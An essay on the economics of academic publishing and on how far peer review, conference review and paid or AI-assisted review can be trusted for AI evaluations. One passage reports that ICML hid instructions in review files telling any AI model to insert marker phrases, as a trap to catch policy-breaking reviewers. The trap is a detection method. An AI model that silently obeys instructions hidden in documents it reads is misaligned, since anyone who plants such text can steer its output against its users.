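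In July 2026, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, cleared Holtzbrinck to take sole control of Springer Nature. It acknowledged that a few large publishers dominate English-language academic publishing, but expected little change in competition because several major rivals remain (*Holtzbrinck can take over Springer Nature*, 2026). In November, BC Partners sold about 3.4% of the company at €21.10 a share, less than the listing price. trend.at's *Aktionär von Springer Nature stockt Aktienplatzierung auf* (2026) puts Holtzbrinck's stake at 50.6% and BC Partners' last reported stake at just under a third, which suggests that BC Partners has about 29% left after the sale.

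Other publishers have quite different owners.

| Publisher | Owner or legal form |
|---|---|
| Elsevier | Part of RELX, a listed company |
| Wiley | Listed company |
| Taylor & Francis | Part of Informa, a listed company |
| Wolters Kluwer | Listed company |
| Springer Nature | Listed company; Holtzbrinck has a majority, BC Partners a minority |
| Sage | Private company controlled by a trust |
| Oxford and Cambridge university presses | Part of their universities |
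| The Company of Biologists, PLOS | Non-profit organisations |

A journal's owner and publisher may also differ. *Critical Care Medicine* belongs to a medical society, but Wolters Kluwer publishes it. Herzog (2026) points out in *Academic publishing as a public good* that some academic associations use their journal income to subsidise conferences and other activities, so shareholders don't receive all the money.

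Journal publishing is still consolidating. Management academics at the University of Bradford founded Emerald in 1967, and it stayed independent until Cambridge Information Group bought it in 2022 (Times Higher Education, *Emerald Publishing sold to Wiley for £337 million*, 2026). Wiley bought it in June 2026. Jha (2026), in *Buying the Middle*, describes the enlarged Wiley as a dominant force in economics, business, finance and the social sciences.

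UKSG's *Wiley acquires Emerald* (2026) puts the price at about seven times Emerald's adjusted yearly earnings before interest, tax and similar items. This implies earnings of roughly £48 million, including Wiley's planned savings. Saving on offices and software need not make the articles worse, but cutting editorial checks could. Wiley also expects to use Emerald's articles in its business with companies that build AI systems.

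Van der Kolk gives RELX's profit margin as 33.9% in 2024, which covers its legal and risk data and exhibitions as well as its journals. *The Drain of Scientific Publishing* puts the combined profits of Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and Taylor & Francis at more than $14 billion from 2019 to 2024, or about $2.3 billion a year. Their revenue from journals was over $7.1 billion in 2024.

*The Scandal of Academic Publishing* (Macdonald, 2025) suggests that universities keep paying because they judge academic performance by counting publications, and the five largest publishers supply the journals that make those counts possible. This helps explain the publishers' high profits, but neither the profits nor Springer's changes of owner show that its articles became less accurate. Researchers could test this by comparing the same journals before and after a change of owner. They would have to do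 more than count retractions, since a publisher that looks harder for fraud will retract more articles.

### How much reviewers give

The best-known estimate of reviewers' work comes from Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*. They began with the 4.70 million journal articles that the database Dimensions listed for 2020. They assumed that journals accept 55% of the manuscripts they send out for review, which means that reviewers also read about 3.85 million manuscripts that journals rejected. With three reviews for each accepted manuscript and two for each rejected one, the total is

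3 × 4.70 million + 2 × 3.85 million ≈ 21.8 million reviews.

At six hours per review, the total is about 131 million hours. Aczel and colleagues valued this time at academic salaries. For the United States, they averaged the pay of postdoctoral researchers and full professors to get $69.25 an hour, which puts the value of American reviewers' work at about $1.5 billion. The figures for China and the UK are $627 million and $391 million.

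Some of these inputs are rough. Publons, a company that tracks peer review, based the acceptance rate and the number of reviews per manuscript on general knowledge of the industry. Aczel and colleagues cite surveys that put the typical time per review at 5 to 8.5 hours, which would give a total between 109 million and 185 million hours. They consider their own figure conservative, partly because Dimensions doesn't include every journal.

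*The political economy of academic publishing* reports that Austrian social scientists spent an average of 7.35 hours on a review, and puts their time at €41.83 to €62.23 an hour. It values one review at €168 to €239, but multiplying the hours by the hourly rates gives €307 to €457.

"Unpaid" here means unpaid by the publisher. Universities and research institutes probably cover most of the cost through salaries, as Aczel and colleagues acknowledge, although some academics review in their own time. When the journal belongs to a profitable company, the universities are subsidising its shareholders. That is a good argument about fairness but weak evidence about the quality of the reviews, because academics may review carefully out of duty or interest and paid reviewers may still rush.

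### Whether unpaid review makes journals less accurate

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, offer a reason why relying on volunteers could reduce accuracy. In their model, authors choose between a prestigious journal with limited space and a large journal that publishes everything else. Submitting to the prestigious journal costs an author c in time and delay, and publication there brings an extra reward v. If the chance of acceptance is a, the author submits when

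v × a > c.

If the reward for publishing is five times the cost of submitting, authors submit when they have more than a 20% chance of acceptance. If the reward doubles, a chance above 10% is enough, so the journal receives more weak manuscripts. It then has to ask its best reviewers to do more work or turn to less suitable ones, and either choice makes reviews less accurate. Less accurate reviews give weak manuscripts a better chance of acceptance, which attracts more of them.

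A journal that paid its reviewers could raise the fee to attract more good ones, an option that journals relying on volunteers don't have. Bergstrom and Gross conclude that suitable wages could break the cycle. They also warn that payment might drive away people who had reviewed out of duty, especially if the fee seemed low, and that non-profit journals would have to pass the cost on to authors or subscribers.

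The model explains how the harm could happen but doesn't measure it. Even in the model, less accurate reviewing leaves authors and reviewers worse off but could help or hurt readers, because some good manuscripts come from authors who would otherwise have been too cautious to submit them. There is better evidence that reviewers are becoming harder to find. RoRI's *The Future of Peer Review* (2026), which draws on published research and 39 interviews, describes peer review as at a breaking point, strained by competition among researchers and by AI.

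Shah (2026), in *Sustainability of Scholarly Labour in a Billion‐Dollar Publishing Industry*, argues that publishers can afford to pay reviewers and should. A rough calculation from Aczel and colleagues' numbers gives 4.6 reviews for each published article, including reviews of rejected manuscripts, so a fee of $250 per review would add about $1,160 to the cost of each article. Springer Nature publishes about 300,000 articles a year, according to BC Partners' *Springer Nature (Xl)*, so it would pay reviewers roughly $350 million a year. The four largest publishers together could probably pay such fees out of their profits, though they might raise prices instead. A small non-profit journal may have no profit to cover the fees.

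### Two journals that paid

Two journals have tested paying reviewers. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, reports an experiment at *Critical Care Medicine*, which from September 2023 to March 2024 offered reviewers $250 in alternate two-week periods and nothing in the others. *Biology Open* signed contracts with a pool of reviewers and paid them £220 per manuscript if they finished on time and the editors judged the review good enough. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* gives the journal's results for manuscripts submitted in 2025.

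| Measure | *Critical Care Medicine*: paid / unpaid | *Biology Open*: paid / unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations that reviewers accepted | 53% / 48% | 67% / 23% |
| Speed | 11 / 12 days for a typical review | 5.5 / 37.7 working days to a first decision |
| Quality, as judged by editors | No difference | Fewer low-scoring reviews when paid |

*Critical Care Medicine* provides the better test of payment alone, which had a modest effect. Half of the paid invitations led to a finished review, against 42% of the unpaid ones. At the unpaid rate, the 414 paid invitations would have produced about 175 reviews instead of 206. The journal paid $51,500 for about 31 additional reviews, or roughly $1,650 each, because it also paid people who would have reviewed for free. A conference abstract by the same team, *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, estimates that paying for every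 review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

*Biology Open* had much larger gains, but it also recruited its reviewers in advance, set strict deadlines and attached conditions to the payment. It used the paid system only where the pool had suitable expertise, so the two groups of manuscripts may have differed. Acceptance rates were similar, at 59% with paid reviewers and 61% without. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) puts the cost of the original pilot at £50,000 to £60,000, of which £16,820 went to reviewers and most of the rest to staff and systems.

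Payment can speed up peer review, but neither journal tested whether paid reviewers find more mistakes. The editors rated the reviews, but a review can seem useful and still miss a serious error. A stronger experiment would put known errors into manuscripts and count how many the paid and unpaid reviewers found. Such experiments are hard to arrange. *The present and future of peer review* explains that consent is difficult to get, that participating journals may not be typical, and that people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

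### The lawsuit over unpaid review

In 2024, four American researchers sued six large publishers (Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer, Wiley, Sage, Taylor & Francis and Springer Nature) and their trade association, STM. According to a brief to the appeal court by the American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports the researchers, the complaint alleges that the publishers used STM's ethical principles to agree that reviewers would work unpaid, authors would submit to only one journal at a time, and authors wouldn't share the content of manuscripts under review. The researchers argue that these restrictions suppress pay, cause a shortage of reviewers and delay publication.

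On 30 January 2026, Judge Hector Gonzalez dismissed the researchers' antitrust suit against Elsevier and other academic publishers without letting them amend their complaint. According to Higher Ed Dive, he found that the complaint relied on "a series of inferential leaps". Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Suit Against Elsevier, Academic Publishers Dismissed* (2026) reports that he also found the researchers had failed to establish personal jurisdiction. The American Antitrust Institute describes this as a ruling about the foreign publishers. In its *Statement on dismissal of Uddin v. Elsevier BV (E.D.N.Y.)* (2026), STM welcomed the decision as consistent with its position throughout.

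The dispute turns on whether STM's principles are a binding agreement. Gonzalez treated them as guidance on best practice. The American Antitrust Institute replies that STM requires its members to follow them, and cites an earlier case in which the appeal court treated a FIFA policy on where football leagues may play as an agreement because members had promised to obey FIFA's rules. (Some members of the institute's boards, or their law firms, represent the researchers, but the institute says they had no part in its decision to file.)

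In June, the researchers asked the appeal court to revive the case (Koenig, 2026, *Academics Ask 2nd Circ. To Revive Publisher Conspiracy Suit*). No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December. Gonzalez did not decide whether unpaid review harms researchers or science, because the case ended before that question arose. Even if the researchers won, the ruling would mainly concern pay, competition and delay. A court could find that an illegal agreement existed without finding that reviewers had overlooked more errors.

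### What authors and readers pay

Nobody keeps a complete record of article processing charges. *Estimating global article processing charges paid to six publishers for open access* (2024) combines publishers' price lists with counts of their open-access articles and estimates a total of $8.35 billion for 2019 to 2023. *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access* (2026) estimates $15.08 billion for 2019 to 2025. In 2025 prices, yearly spending rose over that period from $927 million to $3.74 billion. Charges at hybrid journals grew fastest, from $243 million to $1.34 billion.

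The two estimates are hard to reconcile. For 2019 to 2023, the later study's yearly figures add up to $8.28 billion for 14 publishers, slightly less than the earlier study found for six. Adding publishers should have raised the total, so the data or the method must have changed, and the exact amount is much less certain than the rapid growth.

Subscriptions still bring in a lot of money. The later study puts charges at about $3.06 billion in 2024. Even if all of that had gone to the four largest publishers, roughly $4 billion of their journal revenue would have come from elsewhere, mainly subscriptions. Van der Kolk estimates that Dutch universities alone pay commercial publishers €50 million to €60 million a year. Herzog notes that bundles make it hard to work out what any one journal costs.

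Estimates of what an article costs to produce are scarcer. *The political economy of academic publishing* cites a range of €1,242 to €1,392 for proofreading, organising reviews and other editorial work. *Nature* set its processing charge at €9,500 when it introduced one in 2021. The cost estimate suggests that ordinary articles don't need charges near that level, though it doesn't describe a journal as selective as *Nature*.

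The Gates Foundation stopped paying article processing charges in 2025 and requires the researchers it funds to post preprints. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health invited comments on several possible limits on these charges, including $2,000 an article, or up to $3,000 if the journal pays its reviewers. The extra $1,000 would cover four reviews at $250 each. But under a cap, publishers could still make up the lost income by publishing more articles.

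The business model most clearly threatens reliability when journals charge for each article they publish. A journal that charges $2,000 per published article gives up $2,000 whenever it rejects one, while a subscription journal loses nothing immediately. Herzog, who edited a journal until this summer, argues that such charges press journals to publish more and endanger their role in selecting good work. *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* (Orduña-Malea, 2025) describes the extreme case of "predatory" journals, which collect the fee and provide superficial or invented reviews.

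Large publishers have had this problem too. Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021, retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023 after investigators found large-scale manipulation of peer review. Its journals relied on processing charges, but they also published many special issues run by guest editors, so the charges were probably only part of the cause. Many careful journals also charge authors. Still, Hindawi had earned money by accepting thousands of unreliable articles.

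High publication charges can also keep sound research out of a journal if the authors can't pay, and subscriptions keep out readers who might have spotted a mistake. Both effects are plausible, but it is hard to measure how many errors survive because someone who would have noticed them couldn't open the article. Authors can reach some of those readers by posting a free preprint.

### What publishers provide

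Gunther Eysenbach, who founded a publishing company, replied to van der Kolk in a reader's comment that publishing is much more than putting a manuscript online. Publishers select and organise articles, make them easy to find, preserve them, use software to detect duplicate submissions, and handle corrections and retractions. This work can make research more reliable, since a known error does less harm if readers can see the correction. But the editors and reviewers who do much of the selecting are often unpaid, and Hindawi had already published the articles it later retracted en masse.

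Publishers can also fairly point to the cost of rejected papers. Aczel and colleagues assume that for every 100 submissions, editors reject 45 without review, reject 25 after review and accept 30. If it costs €200 to assess each submission and €1,000 more to produce each accepted article, a journal that accepts 30% of submissions spends about €1,670 per published article, while one that accepts 5% spends €5,000. If journals charge only for accepted papers, a selective journal has to charge much more for each one.

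The costs of handling rejected papers, running software and checking integrity help to explain publishers' high prices, but not their high profit margins, because publishers calculate profit after paying these costs. With margins of around a third, large publishers could probably charge less or check more and still make money. The costs are a better argument against proposals to do without publishers entirely, since someone would still have to do this work.

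Van der Kolk describes how the editors of *NeuroImage*, an Elsevier journal, resigned together and moved to a non-profit publisher, taking the journal's reputation with them. Herzog favours "subscribe to open", in which a group of libraries jointly pays for a journal that anyone can read, and authors pay nothing. Other libraries could use the journal without paying, but Herzog thinks enough will contribute, partly because it often costs less than their old subscriptions. The journal's income would no longer rise with every article it accepted, but it would still have to find reviewers, and the libraries would have to contribute more if they wanted to pay reviewers.

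## Whether the faults of journals undermine peer review of AI evaluations

The editors who left Elsevier's *NeuroImage* changed publishers but kept peer review. A harsher critic might want to drop peer review as well. For AI evaluations, the argument would go like this:

1. Commercial journals exploit their reviewers and charge for access.
2. Their approval is therefore a poor sign of quality.
3. AI evaluations would need that approval to count as peer-reviewed.
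4. So evaluators lose little by skipping peer review.

The first premise is largely true of the biggest publishers, but the second doesn't follow from it, because unfair treatment of reviewers is weak evidence that their reviews are bad. Charging authors for each published article is a more plausible cause of bad reviews, though many journals that do this are careful.

The conclusion would be doubtful even if the three premises were true, because reviewers do more than approve or reject papers. DeepSeek's team added results on newer benchmarks after *Nature*'s reviewers asked about contamination, and those results are just as useful to someone who gives *Nature*'s approval no weight.

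The argument's weakest premise is that peer review requires a commercial journal. Machine learning researchers mostly stopped depending on such journals years ago.

### Machine learning's break with commercial journals

In 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, then one of the field's main journals, resigned in an open letter. They objected that its publisher, Kluwer, earned money by restricting who could read their colleagues' work. They backed the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling had founded the year before. JMLR publishes every article online, free to both readers and authors, and became one of the field's most respected journals. Springer Nature now publishes *Machine Learning*.

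A larger protest followed in 2018, after Springer Nature announced a new subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. More than 3,000 researchers signed a statement, organised by Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, promising not to submit to, review for or edit the journal. It launched anyway in January 2019 and is still published.

Neither protest was against peer review. JMLR sends manuscripts to outside experts, as *Machine Learning* did. The people who resigned in 2001 thought a publisher was charging for something the field could organise itself, and they continued to organise it.

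Most machine learning papers now go to conferences. Many computer science conferences review full papers, and researchers often consider them at least as prestigious as journals (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR put accepted papers online for free, and authors can also post their work on arXiv, a free preprint server. METR and Arena both had their founding papers peer reviewed at conferences, without using a commercial journal. Humanity's Last Exam and DeepSeek-R1 are exceptions, because their creators chose to publish in *Nature*.

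Some of the complaints about journals still apply to this system, and others mostly don't.

| Complaint about journals | Does it apply to machine learning's conferences and free journals? |
|---|---|
| Owners seek profit | Mostly not, though AI companies sponsor conferences and employ many of the people who run them |
| Readers have to pay | Mostly not |
| Authors pay for each article | Mostly not, though an author usually has to pay to attend the conference |
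| Reviewers work unpaid | Yes |
| Reviewers have too much to read | Yes, increasingly |
| Publication takes months | Yes |

AI companies may influence the peer review of benchmarks more than a publisher's shareholders do. A developer whose employees review papers and organise conferences has a reason to care which language model ranks first, while a private-equity firm that owns part of *Nature* has little. Conferences try to limit any resulting bias with conflict-of-interest rules and by hiding authors' names from reviewers.

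### Unpaid and overloaded reviewers

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. In its main track in 2026, 17,310 reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews, or about five each. If a review takes six hours, the figure that Aczel and colleagues used for journals, each reviewer gave more than 30 hours and all of them together about 545,000. Submissions to another large AI conference, AAAI, roughly doubled in a year to nearly 29,000. The organisers tripled the committee that oversees reviewing, to 28,000 people, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

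A conference that needs so many reviewers can't be very selective about them. Verma notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing, nearly always for free. ICML also requires qualified authors to review other submissions, which helps the number of reviewers keep up with the number of papers but brings in some reviewers who would rather not do it. ICML can penalise these authors for poor reviews, a stronger threat than a journal can make to a volunteer.

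No publisher's shareholders profit from this work, but the reviewers are at least as overloaded as those at journals. Replacing commercial publishers would therefore not solve the overload, which comes from the number of papers and from careers that depend on publishing them.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who happens to review a paper. In 2014, its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and had two separate committees review each one. They describe the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the test on a larger scale, and this time the committees didn't know they were reviewing duplicates.

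| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected if both decided at random | About 38% | 35.1% |

The random figure for 2021 assumes that each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers by lottery. The chance that exactly one of them would accept a given paper is then 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but not by a wide margin. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) concludes that rerunning the process would change about half the list of accepted papers, as in 2014.

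The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for the most prominent presentations and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three.

These figures somewhat overstate how much reviewers disagree about a paper's merits. After the decisions, the chairs asked the people who had managed the disputed papers to explain the different outcomes, and in 48% of their answers they said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. Some authors had also put more effort into answering the reviewers who liked their paper, which probably made the two committees differ more.

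Acceptance carries some information. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee rejected. But a single decision, whether acceptance or rejection, is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

Cortes and Lawrence attributed much of the inconsistency to subjective opinion. After correcting for how harsh each reviewer was, they found that the variation in scores split almost equally between a part shared by reviewers of the same paper (1.28) and a part particular to each reviewer (1.27). They also checked the papers' citations seven years later. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor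 papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Disagreement among reviewers is less damaging for evaluations than for research in general, because much of it concerns whether a paper is new or important. Someone who wants to know whether a benchmark score is right can ignore those questions, and would benefit from a review process that mainly removed poor work.

Committees also differ over whether a paper contains a mistake. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe cases in which only one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. NeurIPS rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered them fatally flawed. If that committee had been the only one to review them, all four would probably have appeared at the conference.

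Kim and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which researchers inserted a flaw into work under review at a major machine learning conference. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it. If each reviewer had a 1-in-79 chance of noticing such a flaw, four independent reviewers would catch it about 5% of the time. The result may reflect that particular flaw more than reviewers in general, but it is a good reason not to treat acceptance as proof that the calculations are right. In the same test, GPT-4, now a very old model, could identify certain flaws.

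### Reviews written by AI

Many reviewers now use AI, with or without permission. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, rated 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. It rated none of the ICLR 2022 reviews it checked, which were written before ChatGPT existed, as fully AI-generated.

*Sem-Detect* (2026) compares Pangram's software with a detector of its own on about 600 randomly chosen papers from the same conference.

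| Type of review | Pangram's detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Refined with AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows the true figures, since reviewers don't reliably report how they used AI. The two detectors give different estimates of how many reviews an AI wrote outright, but both find AI involvement in most reviews (56% and 66%). The kind of involvement matters because a reviewer who pastes in an AI's whole assessment may not have read the paper, while one who asks an AI to tidy up some notes has still judged it.

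ICLR lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it, and holds them responsible for what it produces. ICML banned reviewers from using AI in 2025. In 2026 it had two policies, a complete ban and a looser rule that let reviewers use AI to understand a paper or polish their writing but not to judge the paper. To catch reviewers who broke the ban, ICML hid instructions in the files it sent out for review. The instructions told any AI model given the file to include two odd phrases in its answer, drawn at random from about 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (ICML, 2026) reports that ICML caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and rejected 497 of their papers, about 2% of all submissions.

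That trap catches only people who upload the file and copy the answer without noticing the phrases. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. In a later anonymous survey, which left out the people ICML had caught, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI. Of those under the looser rule, 36.5% reported a use that it did not allow.

Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial to see whether the rules affected decisions. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random 1,686 of them to the complete ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the rest. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer, and the area chairs who supervised the reviewing rated them very slightly higher, perhaps partly because of their length.

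The trial is good evidence that allowing AI for polishing and background reading doesn't change which papers are accepted. It is much weaker evidence about reviews that AI writes outright, because both policies forbade them and some reviewers under each probably submitted them anyway. The trial also didn't measure whether reviewers found real mistakes.

Organisers can use AI to improve reviews without replacing reviewers. Kim and colleagues also describe an experiment with more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which some reviewers received automated comments on their draft reviews. Of those reviewers, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who didn't know which version was which found them more informative.

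NeurIPS began its own experiment in 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work alone, to consult an AI model freely, or to consult one with more structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which method each reviewer used. NeurIPS had not announced any results by early December. It excluded its Evaluations and Datasets track from the experiment, so the results will apply only indirectly to reviews of benchmark papers.

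### Whether an unreviewed evaluation deserves little trust

If reviewers are inconsistent, miss planted errors and sometimes hand the job to an AI, it is tempting to conclude that their absence doesn't matter. But there is a respectable argument for the opposite view:

1. Authors overlook mistakes in their own work, and reviewers catch some of them.
2. Most readers have neither the time nor the knowledge to look for the rest.
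3. So readers should put little trust in an evaluation that nobody has reviewed.

The growth of preprints makes some kind of filter more attractive. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Its staff and volunteer moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited authors to two new submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools.

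Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, since the total might have been higher without it. The cap limits authors to two papers a month but doesn't check the quality of those papers. A preprint's presence on arXiv is therefore weak evidence that its results are right, and readers need some other reason to trust it.

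Reviewers could provide that reason, but how much their approval should count depends partly on how much more often they accept sound evaluations than flawed ones. Suppose that 30% of the evaluations submitted to a conference have a serious flaw, and that reviewers accept 25% of the sound ones and 15% of the flawed ones. Review then lowers the share of flawed evaluations from 30% of those submitted to about 20% of those accepted. Among the rejected evaluations, the share is about 33%, barely higher than among all submissions.

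In this example, an evaluation that nobody submitted would have a 30% chance of a serious flaw, which makes it riskier than an accepted one but not worthless. The chance would be higher if evaluators avoided review because they knew their work was weak, and lower if they avoided it only because it was slow. Slowness is a plausible motive. Queen and Zou found that claims about language models soon go out of date. In response, Stephen Turner, who writes a blog about science and AI, advised researchers to post preprints before review, and suggested that they might skip review altogether for results that will soon be out of date.

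### The forum exchanges over *AI 2027* and METR

People on online forums about AI risk argued over these questions in 2025 and 2026. One dispute concerned *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. Its authors supported it with forecasting models. After a critic published a long, detailed attack on the modelling, one commentator praised the critique and suggested that the authors should have submitted their work to a journal. Another was baffled, because flaws in a piece of work seemed an odd reason to want it in a journal.

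A defender of peer review replied that this misunderstood what journals do. An independent editor would have asked anonymous experts for this sort of criticism before publication, and could have insisted on changes. The authors had instead accepted only some of the critic's points, and the defender couldn't see clear reasons for ignoring the others. Most readers of *AI 2027* would never see the critique, and would assume from its many pages of technical material that the authors knew what they were doing.

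That last point is strong, and it applies equally to release posts. A correction that appears three months later reaches far fewer people than the original score. It is less certain that a journal's reviewers would have done as much work as the critic did. The defender also conceded that peer review needs a thorough overhaul, and pointed out that researchers can still criticise a paper after it passes review.

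The other dispute concerned METR's time horizons. In early 2026, a forum writer complained that many people who expect human-level AI soon rely on stories, improvised models and evidence about something else. The writer gave the time horizons as an example of such evidence, because they cover a narrow range of tasks and provide little evidence about progress on others.

A reader answered that sceptics often dismiss such work for lacking peer review, although peer review itself has little evidence to support it. Attempts to repeat reviewed studies in several fields have had disappointing results. The reader admitted that METR's tasks don't match real work exactly, but said that medical researchers still learn from laboratory animals, which don't match human patients exactly either.

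The original writer, who had reviewed papers for computer science conferences, agreed with much of this. Reviewers remove the most blatantly bad papers, so people who can't judge a study for themselves are safest sticking to reviewed ones. But journals and conferences also publish papers with serious errors. The writer thought the real test of a study was the criticism it received after publication and whether other researchers built on it. The writer wanted someone to replicate METR's study with better methods and didn't know of anyone who had.

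The two therefore agreed that later scrutiny matters more than a reviewer's approval, but they disagreed about what to do in the meantime. The writer wanted strong evidence before anyone spent large sums on AI risk. The reader replied that people have to decide anyway, and that leaving money where it is counts as a decision too, so they should use weak evidence and allow for its uncertainty. Peer review can't settle this, because they disagree about how to act under uncertainty, not about METR's numbers.

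Both sides can find some support in METR's record. NeurIPS had already accepted its founding paper by the time of this exchange, so the work had passed the check some sceptics ask for. The accepted paper still contained the fitting error. Reanalyses of METR's public data have since revealed more about the uncertainty in its estimates. The 2025 studies of hacking tasks used METR's approach and may share its weaknesses, so they aren't the improved replication the writer wanted.

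This supports the view that scrutiny after publication matters more, but that scrutiny was possible only because METR published enough detail. When a company announces a score without releasing the harness, the settings or the answers, the score gets neither peer review nor scrutiny after publication. An unreviewed evaluation with public logs can deserve more trust than a reviewed one without them, although people who can't read the logs themselves still need someone to read them on their behalf.

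### Paid review without a journal

The Unjournal assigns this job to someone without running a journal in the usual sense. It pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and the social sciences and publishes their evaluations, but it doesn't accept or reject papers. Usually two experts each write a critique and rate the paper on seven criteria, such as its methods and openness. Each rating is a percentile that compares the paper with serious research in the same area from the past three years, along with a range that the expert is 90% sure contains the right value.

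Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, gave GPT-5 Pro the same papers and instructions as the experts. They measured how closely its overall ratings of 45 papers matched the experts' using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the papers in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.43 between two human experts and 0.52 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. After adjusting for the fact that an average is less noisy than one person's rating, they estimated the model's correlation with a single expert at 0.44.

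The human figure covers only 37 papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.66. A calculation with more pairs gives 0.38. So the study shows that the model and a second expert are roughly comparable, but not which is the better match. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since two raters can overlook the same mistake.

The model pulled its ratings towards the middle of the scale and scored papers 6 points higher than the experts did, on average. It raised nearly all the experts' main concerns on some papers but missed important ones on others. The experts also showed essentially no agreement with each other on openness, which should be fairly easy to check. The correlation between their ratings was −0.03.

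King and Worthington (2026) go much further in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared AI reviews with expert reviews that were well paid and that editors and authors considered unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models and measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

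In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) calls King and Worthington's result a limited demonstration that AI can help authors improve their papers. Turner argues that the decision to publish still needs an accountable editor with human reviewers they trust. AI evaluations pose a further difficulty because the model reviewing a benchmark may come from a company whose own models are scored on it. An organiser could reduce this risk by using models from several developers, as Artificial Analysis does with its AI judges.

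A service like The Unjournal has less power over authors than a journal. Klotzbücher and colleagues, who worked with The Unjournal on the study, tracked what happened after 57 of its evaluations. For 16 papers, the authors sent formal written replies. At least five papers show clear evidence of substantial revision in response, and another seven authors said they intended to revise. If authors don't respond, The Unjournal can only leave the criticism where readers will find it. This may still be useful for release posts, because journals have no power over those either.

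The cost of review need not be an obstacle. In a forum discussion in May 2026, one participant suggested asking The Unjournal to commission reviews of unreviewed AI studies that people rely on. That participant had once paid for a private review of a company's preprint that was never going to be submitted to a journal, and remembered paying $400 to $500. Another participant expected peer review of a university group's preprint on AI progress to take one or two years. Two paid reviews could be available long before that, though the participants disagreed about whether any particular preprint was important enough to be worth the money.

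The reviewers would need different instructions for a benchmark. A percentile for overall quality is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a model really scored 80%. Paying an expert to spot-check the questions and the model's answers, then publishing a list of the faults, would be more useful. The Unjournal would publish this list under the evaluation even if the benchmark's owner disliked it.
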